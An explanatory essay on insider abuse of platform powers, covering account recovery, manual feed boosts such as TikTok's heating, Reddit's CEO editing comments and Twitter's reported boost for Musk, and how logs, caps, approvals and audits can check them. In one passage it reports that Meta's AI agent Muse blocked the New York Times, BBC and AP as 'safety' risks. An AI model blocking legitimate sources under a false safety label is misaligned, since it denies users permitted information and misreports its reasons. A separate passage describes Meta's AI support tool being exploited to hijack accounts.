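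Account recovery is also where the customer's approval is hardest to get. Perch would normally ask by emailing the address on the account, but a locked-out user may have lost that address, or a thief may have replaced it. Requiring approval from the old address protects people whose accounts are safe but turns away some of those who most need help, while accepting approval from a new address lets a thief supply one. A sensible compromise is to notify every address and device the account has used recently and wait a day or two before making the change, unless the account is doing obvious harm. The wait keeps some rightful owners locked out for longer.

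### Reviewing logs and raising alerts

Reviewing an audit log doesn't delay help for locked-out users, because it happens after the worker has acted. Choosing the reviewer is harder. For spotting insiders, Barrett and colleagues prefer the worker's close teammates, who may notice that someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. Teammates can also be friends, and Barrett and colleagues warn that reviews can turn into rubber stamps. For outside attackers they prefer a central team, because several teams may each see one odd event that looks harmless until somebody puts the events together.

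No company could check every entry thoroughly. If Meta had investigated a random 5 per cent of its 50,270 Oops requests, it would have had to review about 2,500. That sample would have had a 64 per cent chance of including at least one sale by a worker who sold 20 accounts, but only a 5 per cent chance of including the sale by a worker who sold one. The reviewer would also have to recognise the sale, which would often require contacting the account's previous owner, because corrupt and honest recoveries leave almost the same record.

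Review works best against people who expect to still be there when it happens, so it could deter an employee who wants to keep his job but not an intruder using someone else's login. Twitter's hijackers moved from taking over accounts with obscure usernames to taking over celebrities' accounts within a day, and a weekly review would have identified the victims only after the money was gone.

Alerts on unusual use are faster. Almost nine hours passed on 15 July 2020 between the first takeover discussions that Gambaryan describes and the celebrity scam. An alert that counted email address changes on accounts with very short names might have warned Twitter while the thieves were still selling the accounts to collectors. The New York investigators found that Twitter's security monitoring was inadequate, which suggests that no such alert existed or that nobody acted on it in time.

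Barrett and colleagues describe a related measure, the tripwire, which is an extra recorded event that most staff do not know about. Perch could create a few attractive accounts that belong to nobody, and any worker who opened one would have to explain why. A tripwire catches curious staff and careless intruders, but a worker bribed to steal a particular account would probably never trigger it.

Patient thieves can avoid most alerts. A worker who sells one account a month would not stand out in a job that involves dozens of recoveries a day. More sensitive alerts would also flag honest workers. If 2 per cent of Oops requests had set off a false alarm, Meta would have had about three a day to examine. A specialist team could manage that, but might not be able to keep up with false alarms from all account recoveries.

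If the software freezes a worker's access after an alert until somebody investigates, the worker stops helping users with genuine cases too. But Twitter's late response in 2020 was far more disruptive. With the scam already running, the company stopped many verified accounts from tweeting and blocked some password resets.

### Live access

An account tool has a fixed set of buttons, so a company can restrict and record each one. Production access is harder to limit because an engineer who opens an interactive session on a live server can type almost any command. Barrett and colleagues note that a record of someone opening a session reveals very little about what they did there. Even if the company records the commands, a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many such recordings.

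The guide mainly recommends replacing open sessions with small tools that each do one job. A Perch engineer who needs to repair damaged account records would get a command that does only that, and the log would show exactly which records the engineer had changed. Building these tools takes time, and no company can predict every emergency, so the guide keeps a "breakglass" route that bypasses the normal permissions. It advises companies to restrict that route to very few people and monitor every use. If staff use it every week, the company needs a better tool for that work.

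Engineers can also affect users by changing the platform's code. In January 2025 an engineer at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, reportedly planted code that targeted particular users, although firm public accounts of what the code did are hard to find. Restricting account tools would not prevent this, since the engineer would not need to use them. Requiring a second engineer to approve code before it goes live is better protection.

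Limiting who can read the code might make things worse. Barrett and colleagues point out that when many engineers can see a company's code, it is harder for one of them to write something inappropriate unnoticed. Perch can reasonably let hundreds of engineers read its code while allowing very few to change the live service without approval.

### Recovery without staff

A company might try to avoid bribery by letting software recover accounts. In 2026 Meta had an AI-assisted tool that helped locked-out Instagram users, partly by sending them password-reset links. Meta disclosed in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the system had failed to check whether the email address supplied belonged to the account. Outsiders could name somebody else's account, give their own address and receive the link. They could then log in if the owner had not turned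 on two-factor authentication.

The attackers who breached Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support did not need to bribe or deceive an employee. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support* reports that the breach lasted from 17 April until Meta discovered it on 31 May and affected 20,225 people, more than 150 times the number of accounts targeted in the Twitter hijacking. The total may include some owners who reset their own passwords, which is why Meta called its Nebraska figure an upper bound.

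Gizmodo describes hackers tricking a chatbot, but Meta said the support tool had worked as intended and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. If Meta is right, training the chatbot to be more suspicious would not have fixed the problem, because the missing check was in the software that sent the links.

The failure also differed from employee corruption because anyone who found the bug could use it as often as they liked, whereas a worker who sells accounts has to handle them one at a time and may worry about getting caught. For six weeks, any outsider who found the bug effectively had a limited version of Oops.

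Meta switched off the tool the day it discovered the breach and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made owners of affected accounts prove their identity before getting back in. This was right, but people who were genuinely locked out of Instagram lost one way to recover their accounts until Meta could repair the check.

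## Controlling manual boosts in a feed

Companies can't rely on complaints to find improper boosts. A user whose post is boosted by a corrupt worker has no reason to object, and the people whose posts moved down to make room rarely find out.

### From predictions to a position in the feed

The weights in X's ranking score determine how much each predicted reaction counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists some of the weights Twitter published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like.

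Suppose Perch uses those three weights and nothing else. For one user, its model predicts a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply to the baker's latest post, a 0.15 per cent chance of a repost and a 1 per cent chance of a like. The post's ranking score is:

13.5 × 0.001 + 1.0 × 0.0015 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02

Replies supply about two-thirds of the baker's score, even though a reply is the least likely reaction. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. That change would lower the baker's score to 0.0115, but it would also lower the score of every other post that might draw replies. A boost changes only the scores of the chosen post or account.

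The baker's post competes with 900 others, whose scores are evenly spaced from 0.001 to 0.9. The table shows how three boosts would affect it and a stronger post that starts at 0.5.

| Boost | Baker's post: score | Baker's post: position | Stronger post: score | Stronger post: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | about 880th | 0.5 | about 400th |
| 2 | 0.04 | about 860th | 1 | 1st |
| 100 | 2 | 1st | 50 | 1st |
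| 1,000 | 20 | 1st | 500 | 1st |

Doubling the baker's score moves her post up about 20 places, which makes no difference to someone who reads only the first 50 posts. The same boost takes the stronger post to the top. Small boosts matter most when scores are close. Bekavac and Mayer found that Twitter's July 2023 code boosted creators eligible to sell subscriptions by a factor of only 1.1 or 1.3. In this example, a boost of 1.1 would still move a post scoring 0.85 to the top.

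Any boost above 45 puts the baker's post first, because it raises the post's score from 0.02 to more than 0.9, the highest score among its rivals. Boosts of 100 and 1,000 therefore have the same effect on this post, but the larger boost also puts much weaker posts first. With a boost of 100, a post needs a score above 0.009 to beat all its rivals. With a boost of 1,000, the factor that Twitter reportedly applied to Elon Musk's posts in 2023, it needs a score above only 0.0009, so the model's predictions hardly affect whether it comes first.

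Even a huge multiplier affects only posts the software has already gathered as candidates for a user. Twitter's 2023 code helped paying subscribers at both stages. It multiplied their scores by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for those who did not. It also exempted their posts from the usual requirement that, before a post could reach a stranger, somebody in the stranger's network had to have liked it or followed its author. An investigator who looked only for multipliers would have missed this exemption.

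### When one account fills the feed

Feeds often have a rule that stops one account from taking all the top places. skills.sh's *x algo scoring*, which reproduces code that xAI published, describes X's version. X leaves the score of an account's first post unchanged, multiplies the second post's score by a "decay factor", and multiplies the third's by the square of that factor.

Suppose Perch uses a factor of 0.5 and the baker has 30 recent posts, each scoring 0.02. With a boost of 100, her posts score 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, so only two beat the best rival. With a boost of 1,000, five do. If somebody also exempts her from the rule, either boost puts all 30 posts at the top, and a user who reads 30 posts sees only hers.

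The exemption would do almost nothing by itself, since her unboosted posts would stay near 880th place. This makes it easy to approve by mistake, because a reviewer who sees the exemption on Monday and a colleague who sees the boost on Tuesday might each think the change was minor. When somebody proposes a new special rule for an account, Perch should therefore show reviewers every special rule that already applies to it.

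### Multiplying a score and guaranteeing views

A company can also guarantee a post a number of views, say 10,000, and the software then puts the post into feeds until it reaches that number, whatever its score. Some systems combine the two methods. In the simulated platform of *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), a new video that performs well enough moves to a larger stage of about 500 showings. Once the platform promotes a video, it also applies an amplification factor.

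Guaranteeing one post 10,000 views takes 10,000 views from other posts, so the effect on them is clear in advance. The effect of a multiplier is much harder to predict. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that multiplying subscribers' scores by 2 to 4 did not mean multiplying their reach by the same amount. The result depends on the user, the post and a feedback loop between users' reactions and the ranking, and only Twitter could have measured it.

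Because of the same loop, a guaranteed number of views is only a minimum. If people like the post during those views, the model may score it higher afterwards, and it can keep spreading without further help.

### TikTok's heating tool

TikTok's staff had a tool for manually boosting videos, which they called "heating". Emily Baker-White revealed it in Forbes in January 2023, in *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral*, drawing on internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. One document described heating as pushing a video into users' For You feeds to reach a certain number of views. According to her sources, staff at both companies picked videos to heat, and TikTok often used the tool to court influencers and brands.

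TikTok confirmed that some US employees could boost videos. Techyes' *Tiktok heating view boosts creators businesses* reports that a TikTok spokesperson said boosting was meant to make the feed more varied and to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators to the TikTok community". The spokesperson also told Forbes that only a few people, all in the United States, could approve videos for promotion in that country.

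According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1–2 per cent of total daily video views, but TikTok told Forbes that promoted content made up about 0.002 per cent of videos in For You feeds. Both figures could be right if TikTok was counting distinct videos. About one video in 50,000 would then have been heated, and the average heated video would have had 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If TikTok instead meant the share of places in users' feeds, the figures contradict each other unless they refer to different periods or countries. The internal figure is more useful for judging the tool's influence because it measures what people watched.

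Forbes also reported that employees had heated their own videos and those of friends and partners, against company policy. According to one document, one such incident gave an account more than three million views. Like the support worker who suspends his former landlord, these employees misused a tool they were allowed to use. Heating a video to win over a brand was different because TikTok apparently approved of it.

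If TikTok already required approval for manual boosts when these incidents happened, the requirement did not prevent them. An approver who checks whether a video breaks the content rules would have no particular reason to ask whether it belongs to a colleague's girlfriend.

### What TikTok has disclosed since

TikTok gave more detail when it challenged the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see it banned. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), which upheld the law, mentions heating by name and says TikTok used promotion to advance its "commercial or other goals". TikTok said a person reviewed each video before promotion, and reviewers in the United States handled videos promoted there. A separate US subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, approved any decision to promote or demote content in the country. TikTok's lawyer also said at the hearing that curation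 took place in the United States, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *TikTok v. Merrick Garland Transcript* (2024).

These were real controls if they worked as described, but they mainly addressed the fear that China's government might use ByteDance to manipulate what Americans saw. An American reviewer can heat a friend's video as easily as a Chinese reviewer can. US officials had also rejected a wider security agreement that TikTok proposed, partly because they thought they could not monitor whether the company complied.

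New investors took control of TikTok's US business in January 2026, though ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, according to Techdirt's *tiktok ban* coverage. The new owners do not appear to have published how many videos staff promote, and it is unclear whether the 2024 sign-off rule still applies. Staff can still be tempted to help a friend, and the company may now want to please different commercial partners.

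TikTok's general descriptions of its feed are little help in understanding manual boosts. TikTok says in an introduction that its recommendation system is designed to be impartial to the content it recommends. That could be true of the automatic system while staff were choosing videos by hand, but few readers would guess from the description that staff were doing so.

### Editorial choice and hidden promotion

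There are good reasons to let people boost posts. A model that learns from past reactions has little data on a newcomer's first video, and it may score a flood warning low because few people "like" flood warnings. TikTok has also publicly defended variety in what users see. Social Media Today's *How TikTok's Algorithm Works, as Explained by TikTok* quotes the company telling users that they may see videos that match none of their stated interests and have few likes, so that they can discover new subjects and creators.

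A feed without boosts is also biased. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Li and Gao argue that adding up reactions lets quick likes and retweets compensate for a lack of replies, which favours sources with low credibility. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their data, replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement for low-credibility tweets and 46.4 per cent for high-credibility ones. An editor who boosts a careful post may therefore be correcting an existing bias.

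But a company can often correct such a distortion with a better formula. Li and Gao simulated a rule that held back a tweet's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotes. The rule moved exposure away from low-credibility tweets without reducing engagement. They used a reconstruction of the 2023 algorithm, so the live service might behave differently. Still, such a rule applies to every account, and outsiders can argue about it. Manual boosts suit exceptions that no formula handles well, such as the flood warning.

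Secrecy makes boosts much harder to defend. A brand that pays an influencer according to audience size may unknowingly pay for views that came from a boost. Other creators may copy a video that succeeded only because an employee boosted it. Users may take a high view count as a sign that people liked a video, and outsiders could at best infer the boost from statistics. The company can avoid most of this harm by disclosing which posts it promoted.

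### Rules for permitted boosts

A list of permitted purposes helps only if it rules out some boosts, and "commercial or other goals" rules out almost none. Perch could allow boosts for public safety notices and for accounts less than three months old, and forbid them for anyone it is negotiating a deal with. A reviewer could then refuse a request without guessing the worker's motive.

Caps on boosts limit the damage when a worker lies about a boost's purpose. Suppose Perch has 100 million post views a day and reserves 0.1 per cent of them, or 100,000, for boosts, with no more than 10,000 for any one boost. Giving one account three million extra views would then take 300 boosts and use up the whole platform's allowance for 30 days, so somebody would probably notice. Perch should also count a worker's boosts to the same account together, so that the worker can't avoid the cap by splitting a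 large boost into smaller ones.

The settings software should reject multipliers above the cap. X's 2025 code still contained settings for a creator multiplier that accepted anything from 0 to 100, although Bekavac and Mayer found that the creator boosts no longer ran. A multiplier of 100 would rank the baker first, and 0 would rank her near the bottom. Perch might set the cap at 2. The cap has to apply to the combined effect of all boosts, because seven rules that each double a score together multiply it by 128.

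Automatic expiry removes boosts that people forget or that a departing worker leaves behind. It matters most for boosts to accounts, which apply to everything the account posts until somebody removes them. A boost to a single post soon stops working on X anyway, because the feed drops posts after 48 hours. Perch could make every boost lapse after a day and require fresh approval to renew it. An account would still keep the followers it gained while boosted.

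Preventing favours to friends is harder. Perch can ask staff to register their own accounts and those of their households, and have the software refuse to boost them. It could search workers' messages and contacts for other connections, but that would seriously invade their privacy and still miss people they know only offline. Requiring a second person to approve each boost helps unless two workers agree to promote each other's friends. For boosts meant to help newcomers, it would be better for a worker to set only the criteria, such as bakers who joined this month, and for the software to pick 20 qualifying accounts at random. Random selection would not work for a flood warning, but a worker has little to gain personally from promoting one.

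If TikTok's figure of 0.002 per cent is roughly right, promoted videos are rare enough to check far more thoroughly than account recoveries. TikTok says a person already looks at each one. Asking who chose the video and whether they know its creator would add perhaps a minute.

Labels on boosted videos let users and rivals do some of the checking. In December 2022, before the Forbes report, TikTok announced "Why this video", a feature that gives users reasons for a recommendation and would be a natural place for such a label. For a heated video, the accurate reason would be that an employee chose it. Perch could go further and show promoted views separately in the public count, so that a brand could see how many people the video had reached without help. Influencers might value a labeled boost less, which gives a company that uses boosts to court them a motive to leave the label off.

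The label also has to describe the real reason. Bekavac and Mayer give a cautionary example from Meta's AI agent Muse, whose list of web addresses blocked for "safety" included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Similarly, unless someone checks the label against the account, a video marked "new creator" could belong to an established influencer the company wants to please.

European law may require some of this disclosure. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommendation systems. Bekavac and Mayer think X's undisclosed selection of "evergreen" content would plausibly count as a main parameter if it is active, and the same reasoning seems to apply to staff choosing videos by hand. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) argues that TikTok's documentation already falls short of this duty for search suggestions.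 The law also requires labels on advertisements, and the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that this should include posts boosted through a paid subscription. A boost for a brand that the platform hopes to sign would be harder to classify, because the brand pays nothing when staff apply it.

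## When an executive makes or orders the change

Rules about access and boosts work only if somebody can refuse an improper request, and few employees can safely refuse the person who runs the company. In 2016 Reddit's chief executive rewrote users' comments himself, without asking anyone. In 2023 Twitter's new owner reportedly had engineers push his posts to the top of other people's feeds.

### Reddit's edited comments

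Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, where people write under pseudonyms and volunteer moderators keep order. Steve Huffman co-founded it in 2005, programmed the original site, left in 2009 and came back as chief executive in 2015. His username is "spez".

In November 2016 Reddit banned r/Pizzagate, a forum for people who believed that Hillary Clinton's staff were trafficking children. *Reddit and the Struggle to Detoxify the Internet* (Marantz, 2018) reports that the forum had gained 20,000 subscribers in 15 days. Reddit said it banned the forum because members kept publishing their enemies' phone numbers and addresses. Some of them regrouped on r/The_Donald, a popular forum for Trump supporters, and on 23 November Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, saw that hundreds of the most popular comments there were about him. Many were an obscenity followed by his username,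 and others called him a paedophile.

Huffman replaced his name in the obscene comments with the names of The_Donald's moderators. The comments still appeared under their writers' usernames but now insulted the people who ran the writers' own forum. Flores reports in *Reddit CEO Admits He Changed Comments Critical Of Himself* that the altered versions stayed up for about an hour. Huffman later told the Washington Post that he had meant it as a joke on people who had harassed him and some moderators for months. "I abused my power to give the bullies a hard time," he said in the interview, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Reddits CEO regrets trolling Trump supporters by secretly editing their posts*.

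Reports disagree about what kind of access Huffman used. Bond's *Reddit CEO apologizes for altering Trump supporters' posts* refers to moderator permissions, while The Next Web's *Reddit CEO secretly tampered with comments from Donald Trump supporters* (2016) refers to admin access. TechSpot attributes the edits to privileges he had as an engineer. TechSpot's account fits the other evidence best. Reddit normally shows an asterisk beside the time of an edited comment, and these comments had none. An edit through the ordinary page should have added one automatically, but someone with production access could change the stored text without adding the mark.

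A chief executive doesn't need that access, but a founder who wrote the original code may never have lost it, or may have regained it without much discussion. Huffman had used it before. Gizmodo Australia reports that in 2009 he silently replaced an anti-gay slur with the word "fog", and that he had corrected typos in thread titles when users asked. These edits were mostly helpful, which may be why nobody took the access away.

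Members of The_Donald noticed the changes the same afternoon and accused Reddit's leadership of tampering, according to Business Insider's *The CEO of Reddit confessed to modifying posts from Trump supporters*. They had an archived copy of the thread from before the edits. Without it, their only evidence of the original text would have been their memories. Huffman then confessed on the site, writing that "as the CEO, I shouldn't play such games" and that Reddit's community team was "pretty pissed at me". A moderator who was furious about the edits leaked messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, and Huffman confirmed they were genuine, according to Tognotti's *Reddit's CEO confesses to censoring insults he got from pro-Trump users*.

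A week later Huffman apologised formally and said Reddit was "updating our internal controls". He also promised to limit his own access to posts, according to Engadget's *Reddit CEO apologizes for editing users' comments* (2016). TechSpot noted that he gave no specifics. Outsiders could not tell whether Reddit had removed his access, required a second engineer for such edits or only started recording them.

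### Reddit posts as evidence

The edits mattered more because they showed that staff could have altered any other comment on the site. The journalist Amelia Tait, quoted in *Reddit's CEO Edited User Comments* (2016), noted that a Reddit user had faced a court case over his comments only two months earlier. If staff can rewrite a comment without leaving a mark, a defendant can say that someone else wrote the incriminating words, and the page alone cannot prove otherwise. The programmer Dan Luu, quoted in the same post, wondered whether other staff had made similar edits that nobody noticed because few people check their old comments.

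No evidence has emerged that Reddit staff ever invented a comment to get someone into trouble. A court could also check a comment against backups, server records and copies from outside archives. If these all matched, tampering would be very unlikely. But an engineer who can edit the database may also be able to edit the company's backups and records, so the outside copies are the most convincing.

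A company could provide such a check without publishing anything private. Perch could calculate a checksum of each comment when the user posts or edits it, and send the checksums to an independent body every hour. If Perch's chief executive later rewrote a comment, the stored text would no longer match the checksum held by that body. The check would miss edits made before Perch sent the checksum, but it would cover almost every comment more than an hour old.

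The edits also raised a legal worry. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users write. The legal blogger Keith Lee compared Reddit with Gawker, a news site that had lost this protection in a defamation case because its editors were allegedly writing anonymous comments. HuffPost's *Reddit CEO Admits To Editing User Comments That Criticized Him* reports the broader suggestion that Huffman had turned Reddit from a host into an editor. That seems a stretch for the millions of comments he never touched, but more plausible for the ones he rewrote, because he had chosen whom they insulted.

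### The reported boost for Elon Musk's posts

Within months of buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk was worried about how few people saw his posts. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk fired top Twitter engineer because he wasn't getting enough views* describes a meeting at which he asked why he was getting only "tens of thousands" of impressions, or appearances on users' screens, when he had 100 million followers. One of the company's two remaining principal engineers showed him Google search data suggesting that public interest in him had declined, and Musk fired the engineer.

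Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* is the main account of what happened next, and draws on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. On 12 February 2023 Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted about supporting the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's about 9.1 million. Musk deleted his tweet, flew back to the San Francisco area and addressed his engineers late that night. At 2:36 a.m. his cousin James Musk asked on Slack for anyone who could write software to help with a "high urgency" problem. Roughly 80 people worked on it. Musk's deputies had told the engineers that they would all lose their jobs if they did not fix his engagement.

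The engineers thought Musk's reach might have fallen because many users had blocked or muted him in recent months. Some also suspected a technical fault. Twitter's software usually promoted accounts whose posts did well, but by some internal estimates Musk's tweets appeared only about half as often as they should have. If those estimates were right, his complaint was reasonable, and finding the fault might have helped other users too.

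The change that Twitter reportedly released on Monday afternoon did much more than repair a fault. It multiplied the ranking score of Musk's tweets by 1,000, let them bypass the usual filters and exempted him from the rule that stops one account from flooding a feed. Staff called it a "power user multiplier", but it applied only to Musk. People opened the app to find a dozen or more of his tweets and replies, and by one internal estimate over 90 per cent of his followers now saw his tweets.

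Musk sent some of those tweets while on calls with the engineers, to test their work. After users complained, he wrote that Twitter was adjusting the "algorithm". Platformer reported on Tuesday that the boost was still in place with a factor below 1,000, but didn't give the new figure.

### Musk's denial

On Friday Musk tweeted that the media had wrongly reported that his tweets "were boosted above normal levels". He said a review of his likes and views over six months, especially relative to his number of followers, showed this was false. *Elon Musk says his Twitter posts were not boosted* (Dixit, 2023) reports that he also described a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as primary tweets. He blamed the report on a "disgruntled employee" who had been on paid leave for months, and said Twitter would take legal action. Platformer's Casey Newton called this "completely false",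 according to Leeman's *'Completely False'*.

Given Musk's wording, both sides could be partly right. He denied that his tweets had gone above normal levels, which is a claim about results, and someone who believed a fault had been hiding his tweets might well see a boost as restoring them to normal. His tweet gave the review's conclusion but not its figures, so readers couldn't check what he counted as normal.

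The bug could explain part of what users saw. Musk replies to people often and had nearly 129 million followers, so a bug that promoted replies would have made him more visible than almost anyone. But it would also have promoted replies from other prominent accounts, and the complaints were about Musk. It also doesn't explain the filter exemptions that Platformer described.

His other evidence was weaker. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Accuses Media of Falsely Reporting He's Boosting His Own Tweets* reports that he pointed to an old joke about buying Coca-Cola, which had received over 4.7 million likes when he had fewer followers. One exceptionally popular joke is little evidence of where the software placed his tweets in February. Platformer cited several people as well as documents, and quoted a timestamped Slack message, so his complaint about the source is less serious than it would be if the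 report had relied on one absent employee.

The view counts are only weak evidence of a boost. One of Musk's tweets that Tuesday, a joke about force-feeding his tweets to Twitter, reportedly got 118.4 million impressions, while some from earlier in the month had fewer than 8 million. But the controversy was also drawing attention to him, and Platformer doubted the accuracy of Twitter's counts. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that engineers built a special boost for Musk, but the exact factor is less certain because it depends on Platformer's sources alone.

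### The list of favoured accounts

In late March Platformer's *The secret list of Twitter VIPs getting boosted over everyone else* described special treatment for about 35 other accounts. The list began in December 2022, after Musk asked why his engagement was falling and an engineer chose a few dozen prominent accounts to monitor how ranking changes affected them. This was a sensible way to investigate, because a drop in views across all the accounts was probably caused by a change in the software or in overall traffic, whereas if only Musk's views fell, engineers could look for a cause specific to him.

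In February, according to Platformer, the team also let the listed accounts bypass rules that limited how often their tweets appeared. These accounts didn't get Musk's multiplier, but the exemption was still valuable to popular ones, which often have several posts that score well. Platformer suggested the exemption might explain why posts by Derek Guy, a menswear writer on the list, had unexpectedly gone viral. That is only a guess without figures for his posts before and after the exemption.

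The list included the basketball player LeBron James, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Biden himself. It is therefore better evidence that Twitter favoured people who were already famous than that it favoured one party. The company also seems to have favoured a few users closer to Musk's business interests, such as the Twitter investor Marc Andreessen and an account for Tesla owners.

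Around the same time, Musk defended charging celebrities for verification as "treating everyone equally". Prakash (2023) contrasted that remark with the report. Musk was talking about verification badges, so he hadn't strictly promised equal ranking, but few users would have guessed that a list of exempt accounts existed.

Turning a monitoring list into a list of privileges seems to have been a small step for the engineers. Perch could make that harder by keeping monitoring lists in a system that its ranking software cannot read. Anyone who wanted to favour the accounts would then have to copy the names into the ranking system, which would leave a record.

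### Why a second approver cannot stop an owner

Suppose Perch requires three reviewers to approve any boost, and each normally refuses an improper one 80 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, an improper boost has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting past all three. Now suppose the chief executive wants the boost for her own posts and can dismiss all three. If fear cuts each reviewer's chance of refusing to 10 per cent, the boost has a 73 per cent chance of approval. If somebody refuses, she can replace that person and ask again, so adding reviewers would slow her down but wouldn't stop her.

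Twitter's engineers had good reason to be afraid. The principal engineer whom Musk fired had offered an explanation Musk disliked, but had not refused an order. His colleagues learned of the firing only days before the Super Bowl. A rule requiring a second engineer to approve the boost would have relied on someone with the same reason to be afraid.

Moving the approval to a separate department doesn't help if the owner also controls that department. Building the rule into software doesn't help either, since the owner can order staff to change it. Internal approval can still force the owner to involve other people and leave a record, which makes the change harder to hide.

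Reddit's case is different because Huffman didn't ask anyone. If the database had required a second engineer's approval, he would have had to explain his joke to a colleague, and his community team's anger suggests that he would have heard objections. He was also acting out of irritation and reversed the edits within about an hour, so even a short delay might have been enough. Removing a chief executive's production access gives similar protection and has almost no downside. He could order staff to restore it, but they would then know that he had access.

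### An owner's rights and users' expectations

The case for letting an owner do this starts from the fact that no feed is neutral. Somebody has to decide how much a reply counts compared with a like, and whether a famous account may fill several places in the feed. The owner has paid for the company and loses money if users leave, so he has a better claim to make those choices than an engineer who reviews code. Giving employees a veto would also give power to people with their own opinions. Conservative users had long complained that Twitter's previous management was hiding their posts, and an owner who believed them might not trust the existing staff to police the feed.

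Users, however, interpret a feed according to what they think produced it. They see a post near the top and assume the software expects them to like it, or that many other people did. A secret exception for the owner makes both assumptions wrong, and users can't correct for it. Others who post on the platform also believe they are competing under the same rules. One Twitter employee complained to Platformer that Musk had made a point of exposing manipulation under the previous management and then manipulated the platform himself.

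The disagreement is mostly about secrecy. An owner's right to set the rules doesn't give him a right to mislead people about them. If Twitter had announced that it would prioritise Musk's posts and had labelled them, he could have kept his boost and users would have known why they were seeing his posts. Disclosure wouldn't satisfy people who think one person should not have that much influence over public debate, but they object to who owns large platforms, and that objection applies to open favouritism too.

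The argument from ownership is much weaker in Huffman's case. A newspaper may refuse to print a reader's letter, but it may not change the letter and keep the reader's signature. Reddit could have deleted the abusive comments openly. Huffman's best defence is that the edits were brief and silly, and that he had received a lot of abuse. By his own account, even some members of The_Donald supported him. The abuse makes his anger easier to understand, but the altered comments still attributed words to users who hadn't written them.

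Reddit used its control of the site more defensibly a week later. The_Donald's moderators had been pinning posts to push them onto r/all, a page of popular posts from across the site, and Reddit announced that it would no longer show the forum's pinned posts there. This probably reduced the forum's reach far more than altering insults for an hour had. It also singled out one community soon after its members had embarrassed the chief executive, and some users called Reddit's new measures censorship and demanded that he resign. But they knew what Reddit had changed and could argue about it.

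### Refusals and leaks

Huffman's staff learned of the edits too late to refuse. No one at Twitter is reported to have refused to build the boost. If most of the 80 people involved had refused, they might have stopped it, because Musk had already lost many engineers and would have struggled to replace so many more overnight. But nobody would want to refuse first without knowing that the others would follow.

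Leaks are more likely when an executive needs help from many people. If each of 80 people has a 2 per cent chance of talking to a reporter, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one will. With two people, the chance is about 4 per cent. An executive who can make a change alone, as Huffman did, faces a much lower risk of leaks than one who needs an engineering department.

At Reddit, users exposed the edits and the leaked Slack messages only added detail. At Twitter, users saw the flood of tweets on Monday and complained before Platformer published its report on Tuesday, so the leak alone doesn't explain why Twitter reduced the boost, though it did show what had caused the flood. Leaks mattered more for the list of favoured accounts, which outsiders hadn't identified on their own. Even then, Platformer said that every account it named was still on the list when it published.

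Leaking is also risky. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk said he was going after the employee he suspected, which would discourage others whether or not he had the right person. Leaks can also harm users. The same month the list was reported, Twitter was trying to identify who had posted some of its source code online. According to Platformer, the code contained information that could help hackers unmask anonymous accounts. A protected way to report misconduct to a regulator would give employees a safer option than contacting a journalist.

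### Boards, published rules, law and outside audit

A board can dismiss a chief executive whom no employee can overrule. Reddit had a board and outside investors, and *Reddit Is Fighting the Same Kind of War That Twitter Is* (Ingram, 2016) reports that those investors put in $50 million in 2014. The chief executive's job was not secure, since Huffman's predecessor, Ellen Pao, had resigned in 2015 amid a revolt by users. Yet Huffman kept the job, and no public evidence shows that the board punished him. Its chairman was his co-founder, Alexis Ohanian. When Ohanian left the board in 2020, Huffman appointed his replacement, according to Fortune (2020). A director who owes the seat to the chief executive may find it hard to investigate him.

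Twitter had no such check in February 2023. Musk had become its only director when he bought the company. His fellow investors could not outvote him, and at least one of them was on the list of favoured accounts.

Published rules helped at Reddit. The site had taught users to expect an asterisk on edited comments, and they saw secret edits by staff as a clear breach of its principles. Huffman didn't claim he had been entitled to make the edits. Twitter had made no equally clear promise about ranking. Musk planned to publish the recommendation code at the end of March, but Platformer's sources expected him to release only selected parts. Even the complete code would not have revealed every favoured account if Twitter kept the names in a separate private list.

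The US Securities and Exchange Commission had already fined Musk $20 million over a misleading 2018 tweet about taking Tesla private, as Dixit recalls. It could rely on established rules against misleading investors. It was much less clear which rule Twitter would break by secretly promoting its owner's posts. The European Union's transparency duties for the largest platforms did not apply until August 2023, six months after the reported boost. French prosecutors later opened an investigation into X's algorithm. At Reddit, the fear of losing Section 230 protection may have encouraged a quick apology, but there is no sign that a court or regulator acted over the edits.

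No independent auditor exposed either change, although the users who archived The_Donald's thread did part of an auditor's job. For ranking changes, outsiders can try to measure an account's reach, but they can't see who ordered a boost or why. Perch could automatically send an outside auditor a copy of every ranking rule that names a particular account, including accounts on separate lists. The auditor would need the right to publish what it received and a fixed term, so that the chief executive couldn't dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. It would also need to test the live service occasionally, in case somebody had switched off the copying.

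## Detecting a ranking change from outside

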